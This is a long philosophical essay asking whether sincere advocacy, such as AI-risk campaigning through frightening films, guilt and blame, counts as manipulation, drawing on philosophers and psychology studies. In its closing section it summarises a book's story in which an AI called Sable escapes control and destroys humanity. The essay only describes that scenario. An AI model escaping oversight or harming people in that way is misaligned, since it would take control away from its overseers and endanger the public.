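A less demanding version requires only that the influence escape the person's awareness. The political theorist Alan Ware suggested something like this in 1981, and the best-known recent statement is *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2018), which defines manipulation as hidden influence. One of its examples is Uber, whose app has responded to drivers trying to log off by telling them that they are a few dollars short of some arbitrary total. Drivers can read the message but may not notice that it exploits people's general preoccupation with reaching goals. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), by the same three writers, includes this exploitation in its definition of online manipulation as covert influence that targets and exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions.

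Everyone at the meeting knows that the film is frightening and that the advocate wants them to write a letter. But a vivid story makes its events easier to bring to mind, and people tend to judge events more likely when they come to mind easily. A viewer might leave thinking that a disaster from engineered viruses is more likely than he had thought, without realising that the story's vividness is the cause. If an influence is hidden whenever people don't notice its mechanism, then the film's influence is partly hidden.

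Ordinary communication can also influence people in ways that bypass their reason. Patients are more likely to choose an operation if the surgeon tells them that 90% of patients survive than if she tells them that 10% die, and few notice that the wording affected them. Yet the surgeon has to choose some wording. The advocate could likewise argue that there is no neutral way to present a catastrophe, because a dry statistic would leave people calmer than she thinks they should be. She could add that she isn't responsible for the fact that presentation affects people.

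The encyclopedia has a good answer to this argument. A man is riding to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he can't avoid bumping into people. He uses the crowding as cover to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse the bump he chose. Similarly, the advocate can't avoid having some unnoticed effect on her audience, but she is responsible for choosing one effect over another.

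She could do something about it, though. Before the film, she could tell the audience that the family is invented, that she picked a virus because it makes a gripping story, and that stories like this make disasters seem likelier. Someone who defines manipulation as hidden influence would then have little left to object to. Her sincerity does not do this work for her, since the doctors in the cinema were sincere as well. (An advocate can also conceal who is promoting her message, which is a different kind of secrecy.)

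The hidden-influence view also explains why manipulation might threaten autonomy, since people can't reflect critically on an influence they haven't noticed. Susser and his co-authors consider this the deeper harm of online manipulation. Klenk and Jeff Hancock reply in *Autonomy and online manipulation* that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so anyone who says a manipulative technology reduces autonomy needs evidence. If they are right, a critic who shows that the film influenced viewers covertly still has to show that it reduced their autonomy.

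The main difficulty with the view is that much manipulation happens in the open. A teenager who nags for a phone isn't hiding anything, and a guilt trip is hard to miss. Some philosophers therefore say that the manipulator hides the intention behind the influence rather than the influence itself. Gregory Whitfield requires only that the manipulator's methods leave his intentions deniable. But the teenager intends to get a phone, and she wants her parents to know it.

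### The graphic warning

Perhaps manipulation can work openly and through deliberation, as long as it introduces something that isn't a reason. Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves a person's options alone and "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". One could develop this idea by defining manipulation as any non-rational influence on someone's thinking.

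This version supports the critic. A shot of a silent house is no evidence about how AI systems behave or how likely they are to kill anyone, so if it moves people, it does so non-rationally. The advocate's belief in her message doesn't change that.

But by the same reasoning, the pictures on cigarette packets would be manipulative too. Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby pointed out in 2012 that a gruesome picture of what smoking can do, or texting at the wheel, doesn't clearly manipulate the people who see it, even if they learn nothing new from it. A man who has smoked for twenty years already knows that smoking causes cancer, but a photograph of a tumour may finally make him care. Few people think that the health authorities are manipulating him. Other ordinary influences raise the same problem. Someone who asks "how would you feel if she did that to you?" may be appealing more to feeling than to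 fact, and a man who wears a suit to an interview hopes to make an impression that one day's clothing can hardly justify.

The advocate will want to compare her film to the photograph on a cigarette packet. Her critic will reply that smoking kills people on a known scale, whereas the film shows an invented disaster whose probability is disputed. This reply is sensible, but someone who judges only the method can't use it, because if the photograph is acceptable *because* smoking is dangerous, then the truth of the message matters too.

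To separate the two, imagine a health official who sincerely but wrongly believes that tap water causes cancer, and who puts photographs of tumours on public drinking fountains, the same method used on cigarette packets. People would want the photographs taken down. Some would call them manipulative, and others would say that the official was badly mistaken and should have checked. Those who call these photographs manipulative, but not the ones on cigarette packets, are using an objective standard, while those who call the official merely mistaken are closer to Noggle. Neither group is condemning the method itself.

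A bypass theorist could accept that the cigarette packet is manipulative and add that some manipulation is harmless. But we would then need a way to distinguish harmless from objectionable manipulation, which is what most people wanted from a definition of manipulation.

Reason and emotion may not be sharply divided. Fear of a real danger can be a rational response, so a picture that produces it can be a form of rational persuasion. This view is plausible in its own right, and it implies that the graphic warning on a cigarette packet isn't manipulative. But this doesn't make every appeal to fear rational, and we need a way to tell which ones are. An obvious test is whether the emotion fits the situation. That is Noggle's ideal for emotion, and it brings back the dispute about whether fit should be judged by the persuader's own view.

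So the bypass account faces a dilemma. If "bypassing reason" means avoiding it entirely, the account misses most ordinary manipulation. If it means using any non-rational influence, graphic cigarette warnings count as manipulative along with subliminal advertisements. Counting some emotions as rational avoids both results, but bypass theorists then face the same question that divides trickery theorists. Noggle, who defends a rival account, raises this dilemma in the encyclopedia's article. The objection is still strong, and Gorin, who does not share Noggle's view, reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument.

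### Turning reasoning to the manipulator's use

Gorin denies that manipulation has to bypass or subvert anyone's reasoning. In one of his cases, Jacques believes in God and is convinced that life without God would not be worth living. His cousin James, who stands to inherit from him, presents him with the best available arguments for atheism, hoping that he will kill himself. After careful reflection, Jacques does. James tells no lies and doesn't interfere with Jacques's thinking, and Jacques reasons well by his own standards.

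Someone might object that Jacques was wrong about what makes life worth living, so James was exploiting a mistake. To meet this objection, Gorin describes a candidate, Green, who is running for president only to reduce greenhouse gas emissions. She knows she can't win on that issue, so she adopts whatever other policies are popular and argues for them persuasively. Gorin stipulates that these policies are also the right ones. People vote for her for good reasons, and she then pursues the environmental programme that most of them oppose. Gorin thinks she acted manipulatively, even though each voter reasoned well.

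Mills describes manipulators as people who use reasons as tools, and Gorin argues from this that they will use good reasons whenever those work better. This is a problem for bypass theorists, and it doesn't help the advocate either. Green is entirely sincere in fearing a climate catastrophe, but her sincerity doesn't make her campaign honest.

In a note, Gorin also objects that Noggle overlooks paternalistic manipulation, in which the manipulator steers someone towards what the manipulator believes is right. For example, a doctor might choose how to word survival rates to get a severely depressed patient to accept a treatment that the patient's own considered judgement favours. The doctor thinks this is the right choice, but Gorin says she still manipulates her patient, though he thinks she does nothing wrong.

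Noggle can answer part of this objection. If the doctor knows that the wording is no reason to accept the treatment but still intends the patient to give it weight, she is trying to introduce a fault into his thinking for the sake of a good result. That is manipulation on Noggle's account too. The objection is stronger if she thinks the wording corrects the distortion that depression causes. Then she isn't trying to introduce a fault, and Noggle has to say that she is not manipulating her patient.

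Gorin later suggested that manipulation is a process of influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons", whether or not it bypasses anyone's rationality. In Massimo Renzo's more detailed account, from 2025, a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she either fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. The manipulator needs her to keep reasoning because he uses her reasoning for his own purposes. Taken literally, the subliminal advertisement that started the discussion is not manipulation on this account, since it makes no use of the audience's reasoning.

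Renzo's account fits the film much better than it fits the advertisement. Viewers who write to their representatives may have good reason to do so. But if the advocate intends them to write because of what happened to an invented family, although she thinks the real reason is a technical argument she has left out, she is getting them to do the right thing for the wrong reason. Her good intentions are not a defence. Renzo says that even someone who manipulates people for their own good imposes an end on them, instead of leaving them free to decide whether and how to pursue it.

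But suppose she thinks the film *is* a way of showing people the reason. In her view, everyone has heard that AI might be dangerous, but nobody has taken in what that would mean for an actual household. Gorin and Renzo both require the failure to be deliberate, and she doesn't intend to interfere with anyone's response to reasons, so their accounts leave some room for a defence from sincerity. The defence requires her to sincerely believe that the film shows people the reason, not just that AI is dangerous.

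These accounts also need a standard for which reasons count. Objective reasons raise the same difficulty as an objective standard for trickery. If the relevant reasons are those a viewer would recognise given his existing beliefs, the same film might track the reasons of a viewer who already worries about AI but not those of a sceptic.

### What fear does to people's reasoning

The critic may care little about definitions and simply think that frightened people reason badly, and that it is wrong to frighten them into a decision. Gorin describes a case in which officials who want more power use a compliant press to frighten the public, then present their bill as a security measure. Fearful citizens are likely to give too much weight to safety, so they let the bill pass without much opposition. These officials are cynical, but the effect on the citizens' judgement would be the same if the officials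 were sincere. Unlike an objection about definitions, this one depends on whether fear really distorts judgement in this way.

Experiments leave little doubt that fear persuades. In *Appealing to Fear* (2015), Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 127 articles covering 248 independent samples and 27,372 people. The studies compared people who received a message meant to frighten them with people who received a less frightening message or none. On average, the frightening messages shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the recommended direction by 0.29 standard deviations. At that size, a random person who received the frightening message would score higher than a random person from the comparison group about 58% of the time. The effect was larger when the message also told people what they could do about the danger, and the team found no conditions under which fear backfired.

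That is a real but modest effect, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a frightening image overrides people's judgement. But the analysis measured how much the messages influenced people, which a critic can explain by saying that fear bypassed their reasoning, and an advocate by saying that fear got their attention and they then thought about the message. Messages with practical advice had a larger effect, which slightly favours the advocate, since people who respond to whether a remedy exists are responding to something relevant.

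Ted Brader's *Striking a Responsive Chord* (2005) reports an experiment conducted during the 1998 Democratic primary for governor of Massachusetts. Brader showed volunteers a news broadcast containing a campaign advertisement, and varied the advertisement's music and images while keeping its script the same. Ominous music and images made viewers rely less on their existing preferences and more on their current assessment of the candidates. Cheerful music and images made viewers fall back on their existing preferences, so if either kind of advertisement bypassed reasoning, it was the cheerful kind.

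This counts against the assumption that fear and thought are opposites, but it doesn't show that frightened people think *well*. In *Anxiety, Immigration, and the Search for Information* (2014), Shana Gadarian and Bethany Albertson made some participants anxious about immigration by having them write down their worries, and then let them read news stories on the subject. The anxious participants did look for information, but they were drawn to threatening stories and were more likely to remember them and agree with them. Similarly, someone who leaves the advocate's meeting and spends the evening reading about AI may be thinking harder than he has in months and still see only one side.

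A common worry about AI warnings is that talk of extinction distorts people's judgment by distracting them from harms that AI is already doing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three experiments with 10,800 participants, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They showed people news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms, or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. That removes one reason for calling such warnings manipulative. However, a headline is much milder than a film about a dead family, and the experiments did not test whether worried people could still judge the arguments.

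The advocate could easily test that for a particular film by showing it to half of a trial audience and giving the other half a plain summary of the plot. She could then ask everyone how convincing they found a strong argument and a weak argument for regulating AI. Fear had displaced the judgement of people who saw the film if they found both arguments equally convincing, but not if they still found the strong one much better. An advocate who learned that it had, and kept showing the film, could no longer say she thought it helped people see the danger clearly.

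The critic shouldn't infer manipulation from the result. Sarah Skwire argued that the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller were too quick to suspect manipulation wherever consumers made choices that they themselves would not have made. Someone who thinks fear of AI is absurd will be tempted to reason the same way about everyone who has come to fear it.

### The same technique on the other side

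Suppose that a week after the advocate's meeting, an entrepreneur hires the same hall to show a film. He believes that AI will cure most diseases and that millions of people will die for every year it is delayed. His film follows a girl with a rare cancer while regulators hold up the AI system that would have found her a treatment, and it ends with an empty bed. He is as sincere as the advocate, and his film is as well made as hers.

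If the advocate's belief justifies her film, her opponent's belief justifies his too. People who attend both meetings will be swayed one way and then the other, and their final view will depend on which film is better made. Neither film does much to help them work out which speaker is right.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, drew the distinction behind this argument in *Guided by the Beauty of Our Weapons* (2017). He calls methods of persuasion "symmetric weapons" if they work equally well for anyone who uses them, so that winning with them does not depend on being right. He counts rhetoric and violence among them. Logical debate is asymmetric because it works at least somewhat better for people who are right.

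Applied to the film, the argument is roughly that a frightening story persuades people about equally well whether or not its message is true, and that people with opposite but equally sincere convictions can both use it. So sincerity can't be what makes the film acceptable, because then it would also be acceptable when used by a sincere person who was leading the public into disaster. This is the best argument for judging the method instead of the persuader, and unlike the example of the subliminal advertisement, it doesn't depend on an imaginary technology.

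A trickery theorist can accept nearly all of the symmetry argument. Two honest witnesses may contradict each other in court. At least one is wrong, and their sincerity won't help the jury discover which, but neither is lying. Noggle's parallel between lying and manipulation implies that neither the advocate nor the entrepreneur is manipulating anyone, though one of them is doing a great deal of harm. The symmetry argument gives the public a good reason to want fewer such films, but it doesn't follow that making one is manipulative.

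He could say the same about the doctors who flashed "Drink water" in the cinema. Perhaps they wronged the audience by interfering with them without their consent. Sophie Gibert goes further, holding that manipulation is never wrong in itself, only when it infringes some independent right. A trickery theorist need not accept her view to think the doctors violated a right without manipulating anyone.

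One objection is that a lawyer can cross-examine a witness but not the film's image of an empty bed, and courts have rules to expose witnesses who are honest but mistaken. This is a fair point, but it concerns the circumstances in which the film is shown more than the film itself. If the advocate stays for an hour of hostile questions, or shares the platform with the entrepreneur, the audience that fear has drawn in can test her arguments.

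Graphic cigarette warnings are also a problem for any definition of manipulation based on the symmetry argument. Tobacco companies used pictures too, and the Marlboro man was at least as striking as any photograph of a tumour. Pictures worked for both sides, so they are a symmetric weapon by Alexander's test. Yet most people don't consider the warnings manipulative, while the Marlboro man is a standard example of manipulation because he associated vigour with a product that causes lung cancer. People distinguish the two by whether the picture misleads, which is again the trickery theorist's criterion.

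### Outrage without understanding

Some people who fear extinction from AI say openly that they want to use different methods on the public from those they use among themselves. In one online discussion, a participant argued that most people will never understand AI well enough to make informed decisions about its risks, though everyone will have to live with them, and that there isn't time for everyone to take a master's degree in machine learning. The participant concluded that those who do understand AI should reach the best judgement they can and persuade others of it, even if those people can't follow the reasoning. The participant thought moral outrage might be an effective way to do this, but admitted that it encourages confirmation bias and tribalism and can provoke violence.

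Another participant was doubtful. He thought that many outraged people who did not understand the arguments would put them badly and might make the whole position look foolish. He proposed a test for anyone motivated by outrage, which was that the reasons behind it should convince a neutral and curious observer without any effort to make them more persuasive.

On a persuader-relative trickery account, the proposal to rouse the public need not be manipulative, provided that the persuaders think outrage is the right response and don't misstate their grounds. A bypass theorist would consider it as clear a case of manipulation as any, because it aims to produce a conviction in people who, by hypothesis, can't assess the reasons for it.

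Yet people constantly accept conclusions they can't assess, often reasonably. A patient who can't follow the biochemistry may still be right to trust a diagnosis, because the doctor has qualifications and a record, and other doctors would say so if she were wrong. Deferring to an expert on such grounds is a way of using reason, so an advocate who asks for that sort of trust isn't bypassing reason if she gives people good grounds for it.

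As the first participant noticed, listeners learn something from an advocate's anger. They tend to assume that a person who calmly predicts the death of everyone on earth doesn't really mean it and is posing a thought experiment or joking. If the advocate lets her alarm show, she corrects that impression by giving them true information about herself.

The advocate's anger is evidence of what she believes, but not of whether she is right. The entrepreneur can be just as angry about the girl with cancer. To choose between two sincere and angry experts, people who can't follow the technical argument need information such as how likely each expert thinks the disaster is, how many people in the field agree, and what either would accept as evidence of being wrong. An advocate could put all of that into two minutes at the end of her film, and viewers wouldn't need to know any machine learning to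 understand it.

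## Guilt and blame from people who mean it: manipulation as pressure or carelessness

In an example from Kate Manne, Joan gives extravagant presents to relatives who she thinks pay her too little attention, and the presents make them feel guilty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Manne tells the story so that Joan's generosity seems to be a manipulative attempt to make them feel guilty, even though she seems to have no conscious intention of doing so. If someone asked, she would presumably say that she enjoys giving presents, and she would mean it.

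Noggle's 1996 definition of manipulation requires an attempt to lead someone astray, and Joan does not seem to be making one. A defender could reply that she intends it unconsciously. But Joan thinks her relatives ought to pay her more attention, so she may also think, perhaps unconsciously, that they ought to feel guilty. She would then be trying to make them feel an emotion she considers appropriate, which is not manipulation on a persuader-relative standard. Noggle could deny that Joan is manipulative, but people with a relative like her may not be convinced.

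Manne goes further and suggests that people can behave manipulatively even while consciously intending not to. If she is right, an advocate who truthfully says "I never meant to manipulate anyone" may still have done so.

### Recklessness and carelessness

Marcia Baron imagines someone apologising for manipulating a friend and explaining that she didn't mean to and hadn't realised she was doing it. The apology sounds odd, whereas apologising for accidentally stepping on someone's foot is normal. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation: Charting the field*, use this example to explain why most philosophers think manipulation involves some intention.

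Baron, however, requires only a modest intention. A manipulator aims to get another person to do what she wants, and is reckless about how she does it. She need not want to mislead anyone or be aware of her own aim. Joan fits this description well.

Suppose an engineer from an AI company stands up after the advocate's film, and she tells him in front of two hundred people that he is helping to kill their children. She believes it. She also wants him to leave his job, so she has the aim that Baron describes, and her defence has to be that she took care over the means. She would need to show that she knew roughly what the engineer does, had thought about whether a person can reason while a crowd stares at him, and would have stopped if he had started agreeing with everything just so he could sit down.

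Baron also treats manipulativeness as a vice of excess in how much, and in what ways, a person tries to influence others. The opposite vice is failing to speak up when one should, for instance by letting a friend drive home drunk. An advocate who expects a catastrophe and says nothing to the engineer might be guilty of that.

On Klenk's account in *(Online) manipulation: sometimes hidden, always careless* (2021), a manipulator need not even know she is taking a risk. The test is whether she cares that her method reveals someone's reasons to him, not whether he has reasons.

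The advocate may have manipulated the engineer even if he has excellent reasons to leave his job. To show that she didn't, she has to show that she chose the accusation because it would help him see those reasons, and that she would have chosen something else if it wouldn't. Klenk compares manipulation to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt calls bullshit, which is talk by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. A bullshitter can happen to be right, and an advocate can be right about AI but careless about how she persuades people.

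Carefully chosen blame can pass this test. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk accepts that a picture, an insinuation or a display of emotion can reveal reasons, provided it helps someone recognise a reason he has to act and that recognition makes him more likely to do so. The advocate's anger could pass if it made the engineer consider the danger properly.

That paper also makes the account stricter, so that a persuader manipulates if she would have used the method even if it revealed no reasons, *or* if the method in fact reveals none. Under the second condition, an advocate who thinks hard about how to reach the engineer but picks words that merely humiliate him seems to be manipulating him, though it is strange to call her careless. The 2021 version gives a more plausible verdict because it depends only on her attitude.

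Klenk admits that his account makes manipulation very common, since sellers seldom try to reveal a buyer's reasons and parents often don't try to reveal a small child's. He accepts this because he does not use "manipulation" as a criticism. So a critic who proves that the advocate manipulated the engineer in Klenk's sense still has to explain why it was wrong.

### Pressure that the persuader really feels

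In Faden, Beauchamp and King's example of the upset doctor, the patient could refuse the drug, but doing so would be "awkward and difficult". Their verdict doesn't depend on whether the doctor is really upset, and the same reasoning applies to an advocate who weeps. If anything, sincerity makes matters worse in both cases, because people find it easier to ignore someone they suspect of faking distress.

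To be cleared of manipulation on this account, the advocate would have to show that people could refuse her without much discomfort. Honest criticism often fails that demanding test. If a woman tells her brother that he has been neglecting their father, he will probably feel bad until he visits, but hardly anyone would call that manipulation. It would be different if she refused to speak to him until he went.

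One way to separate the cases is to ask what would happen if the criticism turned out to be false. If the brother discovered that their father had been away on holiday all month, his guilt about neglecting him would disappear, but his sister's silence could continue. An advocate could defend herself by showing that the discomfort she causes depends in this way on what she has told people about their conduct, and not on her displeasure, her standing or the staring crowd. (A very confident tone can add pressure too, since few people like to look foolish.)

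Michael Kligman and Charles Culver give an advocate's intentions more weight. They think influence becomes manipulative when the persuader no longer aims mainly to convince someone in good faith that an action fits his own rational assessment, and instead tries to get his agreement by playing on features of his motivation that she thinks she can exploit. Sincerity about AI is not enough for them either. The advocate must still be trying to convince the engineer when she accuses him. If she has given up on that and is playing on his need to be liked, she is manipulating him, however firmly she believes he should resign.

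Most of these philosophers hold only that some manipulation is pressure, and few would deny that some is trickery. An advocate therefore can't clear herself of manipulation just by showing that she pressured no one.

### When the guilt is deserved

Anne Barnhill describes a sincere guilt trip. Janice has booked a holiday in New York, which her father, Mike, considers too dangerous. Over a weekend he keeps telling her that he and her mother will be "sick with fear" if she goes. He knows this will make her feel extremely guilty, and he thinks she *should*. Janice cancels the trip.

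Barnhill offers this as a plain case of manipulation, and it is hard to disagree. Yet on a persuader-relative trickery account, Mike is not manipulating his daughter, because he is trying to make her feel what he thinks she should feel. The same is true of the advocate who thinks the engineer deserves to feel terrible.

The advocate might answer that the engineer, unlike Janice, has done something wrong. If Janice were planning to leave a small child alone for the weekend, few people would object to Mike making her feel guilty about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes the guilt trip in its own list of tactics but similarly concedes that it may not be manipulative if the other person's plan is seriously immoral.

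This is a good reply, but the fact that someone is guilty does not make every appeal to his guilt acceptable. Suppose an employee once falsified a safety test. If a colleague reminds him of it to get him to confess, she is giving him a reason to do so. If she reminds him of it whenever she wants him to take her weekend shift, she is manipulating him, even though he deserves the guilt equally in both cases. The amount of guilt also matters, as the amount of fear does. And everyone agrees that small children should not be left alone, but the engineer does not accept that he has done anything wrong.

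### Holly Elmore's charge of complicity

In a public post in late 2025, Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, accused effective altruists of "complicity in the greatest risk of our time" and wrote that working at an AI lab "is literally being the problem". Effective altruists are members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of them work on AI safety, and Elmore had been an organiser among them for a decade.

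She thought the blame was deserved. She argued that meaningful technical safety work will be possible only after an enforced pause in AI development, so people who do such work at the labs now are mostly helping the labs. She also thought that people who hope to change a company from within are soon captured by it and then rationalise together. And she complained that effective altruists had stayed away from her protests and then dismissed them for being small.

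One respondent thought the dispute was over a few uncertain questions, such as how the public would receive a pause movement, how much safety work people can do inside a lab, and how likely catastrophe is. If so, a safety researcher who has chosen the wrong side has made an honest mistake, and strong guilt would be inappropriate. Elmore answered that the disagreement went deeper, because effective altruists assume they must stay on good terms with the labs.

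There is little reason to doubt that she means it. She says she lost a job and a community that was like an extended family because of the campaign. Her central charge is therefore not manipulative on a trickery account that judges influence by the persuader's own beliefs.

It is less clear that Elmore thought all of her readers deserved the blame. She sometimes wrote "many of you", but more often just "you". In the discussion that followed, she said that younger and less involved readers tended to like the idea of a pause, and that her quarrel was with a core group. When one man criticised her tone, she told him that he was threatening not to care about a problem because she had made him uncomfortable. Someone who knew him replied that the man had worked on a project in favour of grassroots lobbying and broadly agreed with her strategy. Baron would count that against Elmore, because taking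 care includes finding out whom you are accusing.

Klenk's account is harder to apply. Elmore wrote that effective altruists would change their minds when support for a pause became more popular, not because she had beaten them in argument. She was predicting what would move them, though this could sound like indifference to whether they saw the reasons, and she did argue with them at length. She also said she wanted people to join because they had concluded it would help, not because she had been nice to them. At some points she denied trying to convince them at all. If she wasn't trying to, she was not manipulating them on Klenk's account, which requires an aim to change someone, though the post did end with an appeal for donations.

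One of Elmore's supporters defended the antagonism by saying it works well for recruiting people who have grown tired of the movement. Elmore should not rely on this defense, since an advocate who blames people *because* it recruits them is engaging in manipulation as Klenk describes it.

Elmore had little power over her readers. She had a staff of three, and she complained that she was the one being pressured, through hints that she would lose support unless she softened her message. Her way of explaining disagreement still put readers in a difficult position. She suggested that they demanded rigour to avoid thinking about a pause, and called their reasons for not joining excuses. She may be right about some of them. But a reader who sincerely disagrees can't say so without seeming to confirm her explanation, which makes it harder for him to judge the charge on its merits.

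### Enmity and judgement

Blame can also affect onlookers. *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety*, an essay that does not discuss Elmore, argues that some activists increase the danger from AI by encouraging groups to see each other as enemies. Its public example is a message in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, warned the US Secretary of War that the heads of AI companies would discard him if they could. People who expect bad faith from the other side stop looking for agreements that would suit both, which makes conflict more likely, and with very capable AI a conflict could be catastrophic. According to the essay, a speaker can promote enmity without lying and while confidently believing that the enmity exists. Sincerity therefore doesn't answer the objection, which is about what the speaker chooses to emphasise and where.

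Several readers disagreed. One pointed out that enmity is often one-sided, and that people treated as enemies may be better off knowing it. Another thought that a speaker who keeps quiet about real hostility also misleads people, because officials then make plans that depend on rivals cooperating. A third argued that nobody will believe an advocate is alarmed if she won't call people enemies when they are risking everyone's life.

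These replies show that calling someone an enemy is sometimes worthwhile, but not that it leaves people's judgement intact. A more careful suggestion from the same discussion, which may help with that, was to tell people that what they are doing is bad without telling them that they are bad people. Someone who accepts that he is evil may feel free to do other evil things, and his friends may stop trying to talk him round. Telling the engineer "Your work at this lab makes the danger worse" also gives him something to check, unlike telling him "You are evil".

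Some experimental evidence supports this distinction. In 2013 Boudewyns and colleagues compared an appeal that made people feel guilty but not ashamed with one that made them feel ashamed, and people who saw the shaming appeal felt more manipulated. Blame may also be ineffective. Washington State University's *Guilt not as persuasive if directly tied to personal responsibility* describes a meta-analysis of 26 studies with more than 7,500 participants, in which making people feel responsible for misdeeds did not persuade them. Guilt worked better when it appealed to a general wish to improve society. An advocate who knows this and keeps blaming people can say that she did not choose blame for its effectiveness.

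### Coming to believe what works

So far I have assumed that the advocate's belief stays fixed, but campaigning can change it. Suppose she first tells audiences that AI engineers are making a terrible mistake. One evening she says instead that they know what they are doing and don't care, and twice as many people sign up. She says it again the next week. After a year of applause she is convinced it is true, though she has learned nothing new about engineers.

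She now passes any test of sincerity. On Noggle's account, she may have manipulated people on the first few evenings, when she had doubts, and stopped manipulating them once she had talked herself out of those doubts. That seems backwards, because her audiences still hear the same unsupported claim and she has become less likely to correct it.

Klenk's account fits her case better. She chose the accusation for its effect on sign-ups and would have chosen another if it had worked better, so her choice did not depend on what the accusation reveals to anyone. Baron can say something similar, since being reckless about means can include being reckless about how one came to believe what one is saying.

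Campaigners often make this complaint about their opponents. In the discussion of enmity, two participants brought up Upton Sinclair's remark that it is difficult to get a man to understand something when his salary depends on his not understanding it. One of them added that such a man need not lie or consciously talk himself into anything, because a convenient blind spot is enough. Elmore sees people who join AI labs in much the same way. But campaigners' salaries and friendships may also depend on the danger being great and the other side being to blame.

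It would be unfair to infer from this that a particular advocate has deceived herself. Elmore lost a good deal when she first acted on her belief, so she probably didn't adopt it for convenience. An advocate who worries that she has deceived herself could look at whether her opinions changed after she read something or after a crowd responded well. She could also ask a colleague who disagrees with her to check the claims that get the most applause.

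### What other people call manipulation

Philosophers mostly test these accounts against their own reactions to cases like Joan's and Mike's. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) says it is still an open question how people in general tell manipulation from other influence, and also asks whether people's politics affects how they draw the distinction.

A small study by Dekker (2024), *Steps towards understanding perceived manipulation in environmental government communication*, comes closest to comparing the accounts. Dekker showed 100 Dutch citizens an invented campaign, from either the government or an energy supplier, that used social norms to influence how much energy people use. Some versions gave reasons for the campaign's goal and others did not. Participants were more likely to consider the campaign manipulative if they thought that it bypassed their reasoning or that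 its makers did not care whether they gave reasons. Their ratings of how far it tricked them or hid its influence did not predict whether they considered it manipulative, although participants often mentioned trickery and concealment when they described manipulation in their own words.

This seems to favour Klenk and the bypass theorists over Noggle, but leaving out the reasons made the campaign seem more indifferent without making it seem more manipulative, which counts against that reading. Perhaps people who disliked the campaign simply rated it badly on several questions at once. Whether the government or the supplier was behind the campaign also made no difference. The sample was small and highly educated, and Dekker measured the bypassing of reason with only two questions.

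Other research suggests that people do take the persuader's situation into account. In *The honesty behind tears* (2025), participants rated how manipulative people seemed when shown with or without tears, in situations that did or did not suggest manipulation. Tears raised the average rating more in the suspicious situations (from 3.99 to 4.44) than in the others (from 3.40 to 3.58). An advocate who cries while asking for money would probably get a similar reaction, even if her tears are real.

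Some experiments vary something close to sincerity but measure something else. Turner, Mabry-Flynn and colleagues (2017), in *The effects of guilt-appeal intensity on persuasive and emotional outcomes*, varied whether the sponsor of a guilt appeal sought a profit and measured how persuasive and likeable the appeal was. Phillips and Shaw, in *Manipulating morality*, varied whether a third party intended someone to do wrong and asked how much to blame the person who did it. *Perceptions of Undue Influence Shed Light on the Folk Conception of Autonomy* examined when people consider an influence on their vote or diet undue, varying whether the influence was rational and whether they had authorised it beforehand.

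None of these experiments varied whether the persuader believed the message while keeping the method the same. Barnhill's story could easily be adapted to test this. Half the participants would read that Mike thinks Janice ought to feel guilty, and the other half that he thinks she has nothing to feel guilty about but wants her to stay at home. If both groups found him equally manipulative, the sincerity defence would have little support in ordinary usage. Jongepier and Klenk doubt that such surveys can settle what manipulation is, since applying the concept may take some expertise. But they also note that philosophers' intuitions may be peculiar to a narrow group.

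## If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: frightening claims made at full belief

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. Yudkowsky founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, and Soares is its president. Critics often suspect advocates of exaggerating their beliefs in public, but Yudkowsky and Soares seem to believe their claim about as firmly as they state it. The sincerity defence should therefore work for them if it works for anyone.

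The "it" of the title is artificial superintelligence, AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task. The thesis is that if any group builds one "using anything remotely like current techniques", and with anything like the present understanding of AI, everyone on Earth will die. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the book favourably in *Book Review*, warns that the authors mean this literally. The authors do not claim to know when it might happen.

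### An argument, some parables and a story

On a page of the book's website called *Are you just pessimistic?*, Yudkowsky and Soares make roughly this argument. Researchers are trying to build AIs far smarter than any human and will probably succeed at some point. Current methods give people very little control over what such an AI would aim at. It could aim at many different things, most of which would be bad for us.

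Each chapter opens with a parable. According to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Could AI be a truly apocalyptic threat?*, the characters include Aztec warriors who have never heard of guns and alien birds who discuss how many stones belong in a nest. The birds illustrate chapter five's claim that a superintelligence would no more happen to fill the future with flourishing people than humans would happen to build every house from a prime number of stones. A reader who finds the birds' concern absurd can imagine an AI to which human concerns look just as arbitrary. The parable makes the claim easier to understand, but it is not evidence that any AI will be like that.

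Chapters seven to nine tell a story in which a company called Galvanic trains an AI called Sable, which escapes control and destroys humanity. Like the advocate's film, the story gives people a sequence of events to picture, but only the story has arguments before and after it. The reviewer for BJGP Life, a site for family doctors, found the book's message so melodramatic that it was almost embarrassing to write down, but thought the authors "grimly persuasive".

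### Whether the authors mean it

According to Transformer's *Book Review*, Yudkowsky began his career trying to build a superhuman AI and gave that up when he decided it could be deadly. People rarely abandon an ambition like that just to make frightening claims. He had published most of his case online by 2008, when there was little money or fame in it. In a post on 1 April 2022, he announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity", saying that humanity was obviously not going to solve the problem of making AI safe. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, calls the post "ostensibly" an April Fool's joke, which makes it weaker evidence of what he believed, but it is consistent with everything else he was writing.

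Wong (2025) reports in *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* that Soares puts no money into his 401(k), the usual American retirement account. This suggests that he is sincere, just as having no survival supplies at home would have made Dunstan's television preacher look insincere.

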